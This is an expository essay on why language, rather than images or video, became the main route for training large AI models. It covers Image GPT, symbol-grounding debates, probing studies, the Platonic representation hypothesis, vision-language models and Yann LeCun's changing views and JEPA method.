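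Words are also discrete, so a network can give each possible next word a probability, such as 0.5 for "melted" and 0.1 for "vanished", and add up the probabilities exactly. The next frame of a video can vary in too many ways to list. If a ball might roll left or right, a network trained to minimise the average error in each pixel will predict a faint blur in both places, even though the ball can only go one way. This made video harder to predict, but there were ways around it, such as sorting colours into a fixed list.

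Another advantage of text is that people can state a task in the same medium as the answer. OpenAI's *Image GPT* points out that on the web, questions often come before answers and long passages before summaries. A model trained to predict such pages is therefore also trained to answer and summarise. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, is not normally followed by pixels that spell "dog". Kaplan and colleagues chose language partly because most reasoning tasks can be expressed and checked in it.

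Finally, the web supplied the data. The dataset used for the scaling laws held 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words, taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The web also had plenty of pictures and videos, so supply alone does not explain why text took the lead. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University consider text a lossy record of reality and expect good-quality text to run out soon.

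### The same method applied to pixels

In June 2020, a few weeks after GPT-3, OpenAI published a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues trained the GPT-2 design to predict the next pixel instead of the next word, from left to right and top to bottom. They left out convolution and every other feature that builds the two-dimensional structure of images into a network.

The immediate problem was the size of the images. A full-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would be a sequence of about 150,000 values, while GPT-2 could process at most 1,024 tokens at once. Since a transformer compares every position with every other, the image would need more than 20,000 times as many comparisons as GPT-2's longest text. The researchers therefore shrank the images to between 32 and 64 pixels on each side and replaced the three colour values of each pixel with one code from a list of 512 colours. At the smallest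 size, an image was 1,024 codes long, the same length as GPT-2's longest text.

The models learned to complete half-finished pictures in plausible ways. To find out what else they had learned, Chen and colleagues used almost the same test as for the sentiment neuron. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal values to name the object in an ImageNet picture. With the largest model, which had 6.8 billion weights, the classifier's first guess was correct for 72.0% of pictures. SimCLR, a method designed for images, reached 76.5% with 375 million weights. It learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, so it does not have to predict any pixels. In the pixel models, the middle layers held more useful information for naming objects than the last layers, probably because the last layers dealt with the details of the next pixel.

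The more serious weakness was the amount of computing required. Training the second-largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, a graphics processor of the time. MoCo, a rival image method, achieved similar results with about 70. OpenAI presented the project as a proof of concept and said it required too much computing for practical use. The result did show that next-token prediction could work beyond language, since the network had learned to recognise objects without labels.

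Henighan and colleagues strengthened this conclusion a few months later. They found that one design, with few changes, improved smoothly with size on images, video, mathematics problems and pictures with captions. ImageNet accuracy after further training also kept improving with model size, even when the pixel loss had almost stopped falling. They suggested that much of an image's meaning may lie in the last few bits that a model learns to predict. In text, as the ice cream example shows, knowledge of the world can reduce the loss on a single word by several bits.

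The most detailed recent estimate comes from Yan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained 105 networks to predict pixels and found that the best balance of data and model size required more than 400 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for text. They explain that the word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, while a single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. Their curves were reliable over a short range. They used them to predict that a model with five times the computing would reach 46.39% on ImageNet, and it reached 46.41%.

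They extended the curves much further and estimated that pixel prediction would pass 80% on ImageNet with about 10²⁴ calculations. That is about three times what training GPT-3 took, so a large company could afford it. But DINO, an established image method, reaches a similar level with nearly 5,000 times fewer calculations. The forecast also goes thousands of times beyond the largest model they trained, and nobody knows whether the curve holds that far.

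### Levine's explanation

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, discussed this with Patel in the 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He said the idea of reaching intelligence by predicting video is even older than the idea of doing so by predicting text, but video models had mostly produced more videos, while language models could do many other things.

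Levine asked Patel to imagine a camera pointing out of the building. A system trying to predict what it will record could study how pedestrians behave in crowds, but it could also spend decades studying the water and ice in the clouds without getting to the pedestrians. Nothing in the recording marks the people as more important. In text, people have already reduced the scene to the things they care about.

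His essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) takes the argument further. Levine suggests that language models gain some of the abilities of a human mind because they learn from text in which people recorded what they had already learned about the world. The models copy parts of human thinking, crudely and indirectly, without having to discover how people learned to think that way. Their abilities therefore need not mean that the mind learns by a similarly simple method. Video models can't take this shortcut, so if he is right, the success of language models gives little reason to expect the same method to work on video.

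The pixel experiments are the strongest evidence against this. If pixel prediction improves along the same kind of curve as text prediction, the difference may be in how much computing each needs, and cheaper computing would eventually remove it. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Position* that video is as plentiful as text and contains physical information that is hard to put into words, but that researchers have used it less. Video models have since begun to do some visual tasks that nobody trained them for.

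These points count more against the essay than against the camera example. If people have already done the selecting in text, we would expect a difference in cost, and the figures from Image GPT and from Yan and colleagues suggest that it is large. The figures do not show that a network trained on video could never learn to reason. Lack of effort was not the whole problem either, because OpenAI tried the same design on text and on pixels within about a year, and text gave far more useful results for the money.

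Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* raises a different difficulty by arguing that the human brain also learns by predicting, with sights and sounds in place of words. If so, prediction from raw experience can lead to intelligence, at least in a brain that evolution has prepared for it. Levine's partial answer is that people look at the world for a purpose. Someone who knew from the start that they would have to play tennis would watch a year of assorted sport differently from someone who found out only afterward. Similarly, a robot with a job would have a reason to ignore irrelevant details such as clouds, and he expects this to make video more useful for training.

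Levine's idea that language models crudely copy human thinking must also explain one of his own examples. In the same interview, he pointed out that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words are pronounced. The model has almost certainly never seen such a recipe, but it has learned about cooking and pronunciation separately and can combine the two.

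## What text teaches about the visible world, and what images add

A language model can write a recipe in phonetic symbols without ever having tasted food or heard anyone speak. Within weeks of GPT-3's appearance, researchers were disputing whether such a model can know what its words mean. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much it reads. They applied the symbol grounding problem to language models, and researchers mostly remember the paper for its thought experiment about an octopus.

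### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends a compliment B often used. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

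Bender and Koller's argument has three premises. First, meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which concerns something outside language. Second, a language model's training data contains only the expressions, which they call form. Third, form alone does not carry enough information to work out the relation. If all three are true, more text doesn't help a model learn meaning. To illustrate this, they imagined a model trained on every Java program on GitHub but never shown one running, and wrote that asking it to execute a program would be patently unfair.

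Some critics reject the definition of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. For example, people know what "unicorn" means although unicorns don't exist. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in sense, the way each phrase presents it. A model might learn sense from text even if it cannot learn reference.

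Others think form may carry enough information. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what the octopus could learn if it had also spent twenty years tapping the transatlantic internet cable. Bender and Koller had already argued that the quantity of text is irrelevant, but they accepted that a learner could get partial grounding from code on GitHub if it could interpret the tests, which list a program's inputs and expected outputs. Web text is full of similar material, such as colour names next to the codes that produce them on a screen, or towns next to their coordinates, so a model trained on it is better placed than the octopus.

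As *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, the argument by itself implies nothing about how well a model will do at tasks that take place entirely in language, and it doesn't cover models that also train on images. Bender and Koller did expect a form-only system to fail a sensitive enough conversation test. They put the bear emergency to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, but their training includes human feedback and often images, so they don't test what a model can learn from form alone. Even if a form-only system had succeeded, that might not have changed Bender and Koller's conclusion. They wrote that if models could learn to translate accurately without any paired sentences, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By that reasoning, good performance on a task shows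 only that the task doesn't require understanding. The argument then matters less to anyone who wants to know what a machine can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand.

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) described five widening sources of experience: small text collections, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. As an example, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text might reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, and pictures add shape and size. Someone who has handled all three knows that an orange feels and throws like a baseball but has a peel and can be eaten, like a banana.

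Their best argument is that writers rarely mention what everyone can see, because they assume readers see the same world. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't by itself fill this gap. Their evidence that text was already yielding diminishing returns is weaker in hindsight. They noted that GPT-3 gained only eight percentage points on a test of predicting a passage's last word, despite having ten times as many weights. But that result was for GPT-3 without examples, and it did much better when given a few.

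### Colours, maps and board games

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is strongest if only causal or informational links can connect a representation to the world. If a matching structure can also connect them, researchers can test by experiment whether the relations among a model's vectors match the relations among the things its words refer to.

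Colour is a good test because text can name colours but not show them. In 2021 a group led by Mostafa Abdou compared the representations of colour words in language models such as BERT with a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The colour names came from 51 Americans who had labelled 330 samples. Words that were closer together in the models tended to name colours that look more alike, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced the result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They also computed roughly the same layout from photographs, using only which colours tend to occur near each other.

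Text contains the information that orange lies between red and yellow, but a model could learn this without knowing which colour orange is. On an idealised colour wheel, turning every hue by the same amount would leave all the distances between them unchanged, so the distances alone can't identify any colour. Identifying a few colours would remove the ambiguity, and in 2022 two researchers at Brown University tested whether a few examples were enough. When they showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid written as text, it could often work out related words such as "right", though smaller models struggled.

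The results for geography are similar. In 2023 two researchers at MIT gave Meta's text-only model Llama 2 the names of about 40,000 places. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from a network's internal numbers, without changing the network's weights. The probe accounted for 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude among places it had not been trained on. It did much worse on places within New York City. When the researchers left whole countries out of the probe's training, it tended to put them in the right direction but at the wrong position. The model may have got its map from travel writing and news, or partly from pages that list coordinates. The probe results don't show which of these sources mattered, or whether the model uses the map when it answers a question.

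In 2022 Kenneth Li, then at Harvard, and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of the board game Othello. Each game was only a list of moves, such as "E3, D3", with no indication that there was a board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and its error rate fell from 93% before training to 0.01%. The researchers trained another version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with the fourth, its error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation.

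A probe could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with 1.7% errors, compared with 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the network's internal numbers so that the probe read a different piece on one square. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game. The network therefore used its representation of the board to predict moves.

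*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, presents two objections. The first is that a later analysis found that the network relied on many small rules, some false in general, such as that square B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. The second is that the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, whereas a description never fully determines a physical scene. The first objection is compatible with Li's result, since imperfect rules can together still produce a nearly correct board. The second limits how far the result extends, because next-token prediction can recover a hidden situation that the text determines, but no method can recover details that the text leaves open.

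### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues went further and conjectured that large enough vision models and language models will come to represent the world in the same way, because pictures and words both reflect the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows that things cast on a cave wall.

The test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. The score compares the ten pictures most similar to each picture with the ten captions most similar to its caption. It is the share of those ten pictures whose own captions are in the second list, averaged over all the pairs. If three of the ten pictures most similar to a lighthouse photograph have captions in the second list, that pair scores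 0.3. Identical arrangements would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01.

The highest score was 0.16, and better language models generally scored higher. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong similarity or large differences. They also acknowledged that some information exists in only one medium. Words hardly convey what a solar eclipse looks like, for example, and no picture clearly expresses a belief in free speech. They still thought language models would achieve some visual grounding without paired images and text, and that such pairs might mainly make learning more efficient. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses findings of this kind to respond to the octopus thought experiment.

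Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that the small collection of pictures had made the evidence for the hypothesis look stronger than it was. Among 1,024 pictures there may be only a few cars, so those are a car's nearest neighbours in both models. Among millions, the nearest neighbours in the vision model are cars photographed in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make. With 15 million pictures, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of this size. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the neighbour lists were kept at about 1% of the collection, which tests agreement on broad categories. Longer captions improved the score only up to 100 to 250 words, and captions of up to 500 words didn't close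 the gap.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher reasoning scores were no longer more similar to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in November, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), that the captions were partly responsible for this result. With detailed captions written by people, similarity to a vision model rose with scores on a general-knowledge exam (a correlation of 0.66), though not significantly with scores on mathematics problems. Separately trained vision and language models reached a similarity above 0.3, well below the figure of about 0.5 for two models trained on the same medium.

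In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found a reason to expect the gap to last. They collected pictures for 746 concepts and tried the word2vec analogy puzzles on both kinds of model. Language models put the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Pictures of Paris and France don't differ the way pictures of London and Britain do. Captions can also leave out large visual differences. Two photographs of small birds on branches had captions with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, but the similarity between the images was −0.06.

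*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar arrangements of vectors do not settle what a vector stands for, since it might track cats or something that merely tends to occur with cats. This objection would apply even to a high score. The measurements support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which text and images teach much the same broad categories, but they count against the strong version and so against the idea that text could eventually make images redundant.

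### How language models acquired sight

CLIP, which OpenAI published in January 2021, was the first method to connect images and text at scale. It learned from 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text, so nobody had to label anything. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each text. Training, called contrastive learning, makes the vectors of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar.

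Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the similarities partway through training are as follows.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a wolf in the snow" | "a mug on a desk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Photo of the wolf | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Photo of the mug | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

CLIP turns each row into probabilities:

p(caption j | photo i) = exp(t · s_ij) / Σ exp(t · s_ik)

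Here s_ij is the similarity of photo i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and t is a learned factor that sharpens the differences. If t is 10, the dog photo's correct caption gets a probability of 0.84 and the mug's gets 0.99. The wolf's gets only 0.27, because the network still scores the dog caption as more similar to the wolf photo. The loss, −log₂ p, is 0.2 bits for the dog, almost nothing for the mug and 1.9 bits for the wolf, so most of the correction goes to the wolf. CLIP does the same for the columns, where each caption is matched to its photo. Its training batches had 32,768 pairs.

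A trained CLIP can sort pictures zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the categories. To tell dogs from wolves, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf" and takes whichever text CLIP scores as closer to the picture. On ImageNet, CLIP's first guess was right 76.2% of the time, as good as a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. But in training, CLIP only has to learn enough to tell a picture's caption from the others in the batch. "A cup on a book" and "a book on a cup" rarely appear in the same batch, so training does little to teach CLIP which object is on top. CLIP also mistook an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" for an iPod.

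CLIP can match texts to pictures but cannot write text, which Flamingo does with a language model. DeepMind kept the weights of the language model and the image network fixed and trained only new layers between them. Some of these layers compressed each picture into 64 vectors, and others, inserted into the language model, let it use those vectors as it wrote. The inserted layers contributed nothing at the start of training, so the system began as an ordinary language model and gradually learned to use the pictures.

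LLaVA, which researchers at Wisconsin, Microsoft and Columbia released in 2023, was much simpler. It used a single matrix to convert CLIP's image vectors into the form that the language model used for words. About 600,000 captioned pictures were enough to train the matrix. The team then trained the model to hold conversations about pictures, using 158,000 examples that a text-only version of GPT-4 had written from captions and lists of object positions. The whole training took less than a day on eight graphics cards because the language model had already learned most of what it needed for these conversations.

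Later developers trained models on several media from the start. Google said in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini this way. In 2024, Meta's Chameleon turned each picture into 1,024 codes from a fixed list and predicted text and picture codes in one sequence, much as Image GPT had done for pictures alone. Mixed training makes it harder to tell what a model learned from each medium. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues note in *Visual General Intelligence* (2026) that it remains difficult to tell which of these models' abilities come from visual experience and which from the language model.

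### Answering without looking

This difficulty had already appeared in the first large test of questions about pictures. In a 2016 talk (*Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning*), Larry Zitnick, a research lead at Facebook, proposed visual question answering as a kind of Turing test for vision and reasoning. He had helped to create the main dataset, VQA, the year before. It contained about 760,000 questions, and a program had to combine information from the picture and the question to answer them.

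Programs could often answer questions about pictures without seeing them. Answering "yes" to everything scored 30%. A network that received the questions without the pictures scored 50%, and adding the pictures raised this only to 58%, compared with 83% for people. Many answers could be guessed from the wording of the question. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "two" to 39% of those beginning "How many". People also rarely ask whether there is a clock in a picture unless there is one, so the answer to such questions is usually "yes".

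A second version of the VQA test, released in 2017, paired most questions with two similar pictures that required different answers. The score without pictures fell to 44%, while the best program that used them got 62%. Flamingo reached 82% in 2022, after extra training on the test's own examples. A large part of that gain must have come from the pictures, since a model can't get both answers in a pair right without seeing them. The episode also made it good practice to report a model's score without the pictures.

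### What images contribute to training

Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran the most informative experiment on the value of each medium, reported in *Beyond Language Modeling* (March 2026). They trained models from scratch on text, video, captioned pictures and recordings of robots moving about. This mattered because most earlier models had inherited an unknown amount of knowledge from an already trained language model. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from corrupted image vectors.

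Adding visual data to the training did almost no harm to language performance. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the text alone, though it did slightly worse on an unusual collection of notes. Captioned images did more harm than video, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the captions' style differing from normal text.

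Text helped vision more clearly. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the pictures the model generated, probably because the test gave its instructions in words. Mixed data also helped models answer questions about pictures. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of picture questions did worse than every model trained on only 20 billion, plus 80 billion of video, captioned pictures or plain text. Predicting what a robot's camera would see after a given movement required even less task-specific data. Performance levelled off when recordings of such movements made up just 1% of the training data.

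These results favour combining text with visual data, but they don't favour starting with vision. The image vectors came from SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP that had learned from captions, so even the video without text passed through a network shaped by language before reaching the model. The language test also measured only how well the model predicted text on average, so the score might hardly have changed even if video had taught the model how scales or falling objects behave.

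As models grow, the amount of data they need also rises much faster for vision than for language. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports that the optimal amount of data rose with computing to the power 0.63 for vision and 0.53 for language. If the rest of the computing goes into model size, a model ten times as large needs about 13 times as much text but 50 times as much visual data. The ratio of visual data to text needed is about 51 times as high at a trillion weights as at a billion. This agrees with the pixel experiments at Google DeepMind and helps to explain why starting with language required fewer resources, even for systems that would later be given vision.

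Text also gives a model some visual ability before it has seen anything. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which text-only models wrote code that draws pictures, and a vision network trained only on those drawings learned to represent images decently. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) divides this ability into perception and reasoning. Reasoning about images came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving with more such text. Text that describes how things look was also crucial, but its benefit levelled off quickly. That plateau fits Bisk and colleagues' point about omission, since further descriptions mostly repeat what people bother to mention.

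### Seeing badly with good language

Knowledge learned from text can also override what an image shows. When a model is shown a three-legged chicken and reports two legs, it is relying on what it learned about chickens from text. Researchers have designed tests in which such knowledge is little help.

| Test | What it asks | Model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (2024) | Depth, matching points, jigsaw pieces and similar tasks | GPT-4V: 51% (guessing gives 38%) | 96% |
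| VSI-Bench (2024) | Distances, sizes and routes in filmed rooms | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 45% | 79% |
| BabyVision (2026) | Visual puzzles that need little language | Gemini 3 Pro: 50% | 94% |

The models in the table are at least a year old, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the scores are a lower bound on what the best systems can do in late 2026. Low scores on a test have tended to rise quickly once developers paid attention to it. Still, Gemini 3 Pro solved only half of a set of puzzles designed for minds with little language, even though it had done well on questions about recorded lectures.

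A 2025 test of familiar things with one change, such as a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, shows how strongly prior knowledge can influence a model's answers. Five leading models of the time counted correctly in only 17% of cases on average. They had no trouble with the normal versions, but a model that couldn't see the images would also do well on those from prior knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that poor translation between the visual and linguistic parts of a model causes many such failures. They showed that a combined model can fail to recognise a concept that both its parts have learned if the concept is missing from the paired data used to connect them. Models whose parts were more similar before being connected also made fewer of the familiar mistakes. That is a correlation, and the better-matched parts may have been better in other ways. If the explanation is right, a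 larger language model alone will not fix these failures, but more varied pairs of pictures and text should help.

### Whether combining media is enough

Spiegel's essay in The Gradient rejects joining models of language, vision and action, an approach he considers sure to fail in the near term. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. He requires general AI to repair cars and untie knots, while the definition used here covers only intellectual tasks. He observes that sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper.

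His technical objection is that developers decide in advance how to divide up the senses and then force the parts into one vector space. One picture can have many correct captions, and one instruction can lead to many correct movements, so pulling matching pairs together oversimplifies how they relate. The evidence from 2026 supports this objection. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models organise detail differently, and Gideoni and colleagues linked poor matches between the two kinds of model to mistakes.

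Spiegel would prefer a system that handles all its input together and develops specialised parts by itself. Tong and colleagues built something close to this for text and images. Each layer of their network contained 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and the network learned which 16 to use for each token. The researchers didn't assign experts to text or images, but most came to specialise in text, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more experts for images or for both. The model used largely the same experts to process pictures it was describing as to generate new ones. It did better at both language and image generation than versions in which the researchers had divided the experts themselves. So a multimodal model doesn't have to be the patchwork that Spiegel criticises, though this one still received its images through a ready-made encoder.

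Spiegel's remaining objection is that such models copy concepts people have already formed and don't learn to form their own through action. These experiments don't refute it. Tong and colleagues' model could predict the view after a robot's movement from very little specialized data, which suggests that training on video teaches a model something about the results of actions. But predicting where a robot will end up is much easier than untying a knot, which depends on touch and on correcting small errors as they happen. Captions, videos and web pages contain almost no record of touch or of these corrections.

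## Yann LeCun's changing view of language, 2014 to 2026

Yann LeCun is now the best-known advocate of learning from video before language. In 2015, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni wrote their language-first roadmap at Facebook's AI laboratory, which LeCun ran. For a time, he too described language as the field's next big task.

### What he said in 2014, 2015 and 2018

LeCun answered questions on Reddit in May 2014, five months after joining Facebook. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* quotes him naming language understanding, video, and control and planning as the next frontiers for deep learning. In another answer he named only language. He expected the biggest applications of the coming decade to be dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots. He also thought progress in video and language would depend on learning without labels, which few researchers believed they could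 yet do well.

By August 2015 he sounded more confident about language. "The revolution is on the way," he told MIT Technology Review, and he had hired everyone he could find to work on it. But in the same interview he said that language itself was "not that complicated" and that the hard part was the common sense behind it, meaning a grasp of basic physical reality. For example, he wanted a computer to understand from "Yann picked up the bottle and walked out of the room" that the bottle had left the room too.

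On 2 February 2018 LeCun debated the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning, mostly about how much structure researchers should build into a neural network. According to Abigail See (2018), who moderated, Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data, while LeCun called it a "necessary evil" that better learning methods would make obsolete. In the last few minutes LeCun said that language was "number 300 in the list of 500 problems that we need to face", according to a transcription in *LeCun*, a foldl.me blog post by a former student of Manning's. He said researchers should first work on the parts of intelligence that have nothing to do with language. As evidence he pointed to orangutans, which he considered almost as intelligent as people although they have no language.

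Manning replied that language is crucial to general intelligence because it lets individuals share what they know, and so turns individual intelligence into the intelligence of a society. His reply points to a weakness in the orangutan example, which shows that an animal can perceive, plan and use tools without language, but not that anything can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, such as medicine or law, without access to what earlier generations wrote down.

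The blog post presents the remark as a change of heart, and LeCun's priorities had changed. In 2014 he put language among the first things to work on, but in 2018 he wanted to start elsewhere. His view of what makes language hard had barely changed, since he had already called language "not that complicated" in 2015 and had named video and planning as frontiers alongside language in 2014. The number 300 also deserves little weight, because See thought he was perhaps being a little provocative. The blog post notes that "we" could have meant Facebook's laboratory or the whole field. The laboratory kept working on language, and in 2023 it released LLaMA, one of the most widely used language models of its time.

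Later events partly supported both men. Manning had complained that big data and big computers had "perverted the field" of language research by rewarding superficial systems, and he wanted more built-in structure. LeCun wanted machines to learn without labels, by constantly predicting "everything from everything". GPT-1, which appeared four months after the debate, was much closer to LeCun's approach, with a general-purpose network, a lot of text and no built-in grammar. The kind of learning LeCun favoured had its greatest success on language, the problem he had ranked 300th, and for a reason close to Manning's, that text contains the knowledge people have shared.

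### Learning by watching

LeCun's positive case starts from how quickly people and animals learn new skills. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2022, he compared a teenager learning to drive with a program that learns by trial and error. The program would have to run off a cliff thousands of times before it learned to avoid doing so, whereas the teenager already knows to avoid it because years of watching the world have taught them how objects move and fall. LeCun thinks babies learn most of this background knowledge by watching in their first months, before they can do much or understand any words.

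LeCun attributes the difference partly to how much feedback each kind of learning provides. A reward is a single number that arrives once in a while. A label from ImageNet's thousand categories carries just under 10 bits. When a machine learns by predicting the next two seconds of a video, the feedback is the footage itself, which is about 12.6 million bits before compression at 256 by 256 pixels and four frames a second.

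A machine that can predict the results of its actions can also plan. LeCun based this idea on model predictive control, a method engineers use for rockets. The controller predicts where several sequences of actions would lead, takes the first step of the best one, and then plans again from the new situation. Engineers usually write the predictive model by hand. LeCun said the big challenge for the next decade of AI was learning such models from the messy real world.

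In 2022, LeCun said that training models to fill in missing words had been very successful for text, but that training on video had not, because a scene can continue in too many ways to list. Developers of language models took this as a reason to use text, while LeCun saw it as the problem to solve, since a cat learns about the physical world with about 800 million neurons and no language.

### How much a four-year-old sees

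Geoffrey Hinton had made a related argument on Reddit in November 2014. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. If experience has to set all those connections, a person must take in about 100,000 pieces of information per second, and Hinton argued that only the senses deliver that much. He concluded that people must learn mostly without labels, but he was not comparing sight with text.

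In 2024, LeCun added the claim that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest language models. He used more cautious figures in later talks.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Total for the language model | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's time awake | 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
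| Signal from both eyes | 2 million nerve fibres at 10 bytes a second | 2 million nerve fibres at 1 byte a second |
| Total for the child | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's total divided by the model's | 58 | 1.3 |

The time awake is about 11 hours a day for four years, or 57.6 million seconds. The versions differ mostly in their estimate for the nerve fibres. The lower figure is better, because a 2006 study of guinea pig retinas led to an estimate of about 10 million bits a second for a human eye, or slightly more than one byte per fibre. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, which at three bytes each is almost as much data as the child's total. LeCun still used the comparison in July 2026, when *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns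 from all the text online. The byte counts no longer support that argument, though his conclusion may still be true.

A more basic objection is that the number of raw bytes doesn't measure useful information. A television tuned to static produces more unpredictable data than a film, but viewers learn nothing from it. Much of what a small child sees is the same few rooms, and the two eyes send nearly the same picture. Text, by contrast, consists of things somebody thought worth writing down. Children born blind also acquire language and common sense without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation.

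LeCun answers that repetition is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. He is right that nothing can learn from pure noise, but if most of the bytes repeat what the others contain, counting them overstates how much there is to learn. His own research gives another reason for doubt. V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta trained under his direction, had more than a million hours of video to learn from. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model does not have a four-year-old's understanding of the world. A child handles things and sees the results, so the way the data arrives probably matters more than its volume.

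### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In 2022, LeCun proposed a way around the difficulty with video, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, as a word vector represents a word. JEPA predicts the embedding of a missing part of the data rather than its pixels. This fit a preference he had expressed in 2014, when he listed four uses for learning without labels, including compressing data and generating new examples, and said that he was interested only in learning good representations.

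*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for video. The system cuts each 16-frame training clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. At 256 by 256 pixels, this gives 2,048 blocks.

The system then hides some regions of the picture for the whole length of the clip. If it hid a region in only a few frames, the network could copy the answer from the frames before or after. A transformer called the encoder turns each visible block into an embedding. A smaller transformer, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the embeddings of what is hidden. A second encoder sees the complete clip and supplies the right answers. The error for each hidden block is

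error = Σ |predicted number − target number|

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding. In a toy example with two numbers per block, the target for a hidden piece of a rolling ball is (0.8, 0.1) and the prediction is (0.5, 0.3). The error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

If both encoders turned every block of every video into (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) and the error would be zero, but the embeddings would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by setting the second encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, instead of training them directly. At each step, they might keep 99.9% of their old values and take 0.1% from the first encoder's new weights. The first encoder then can't reduce the error by moving the targets towards a constant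 along with its own output. This works in practice, though nobody has proved that it must.

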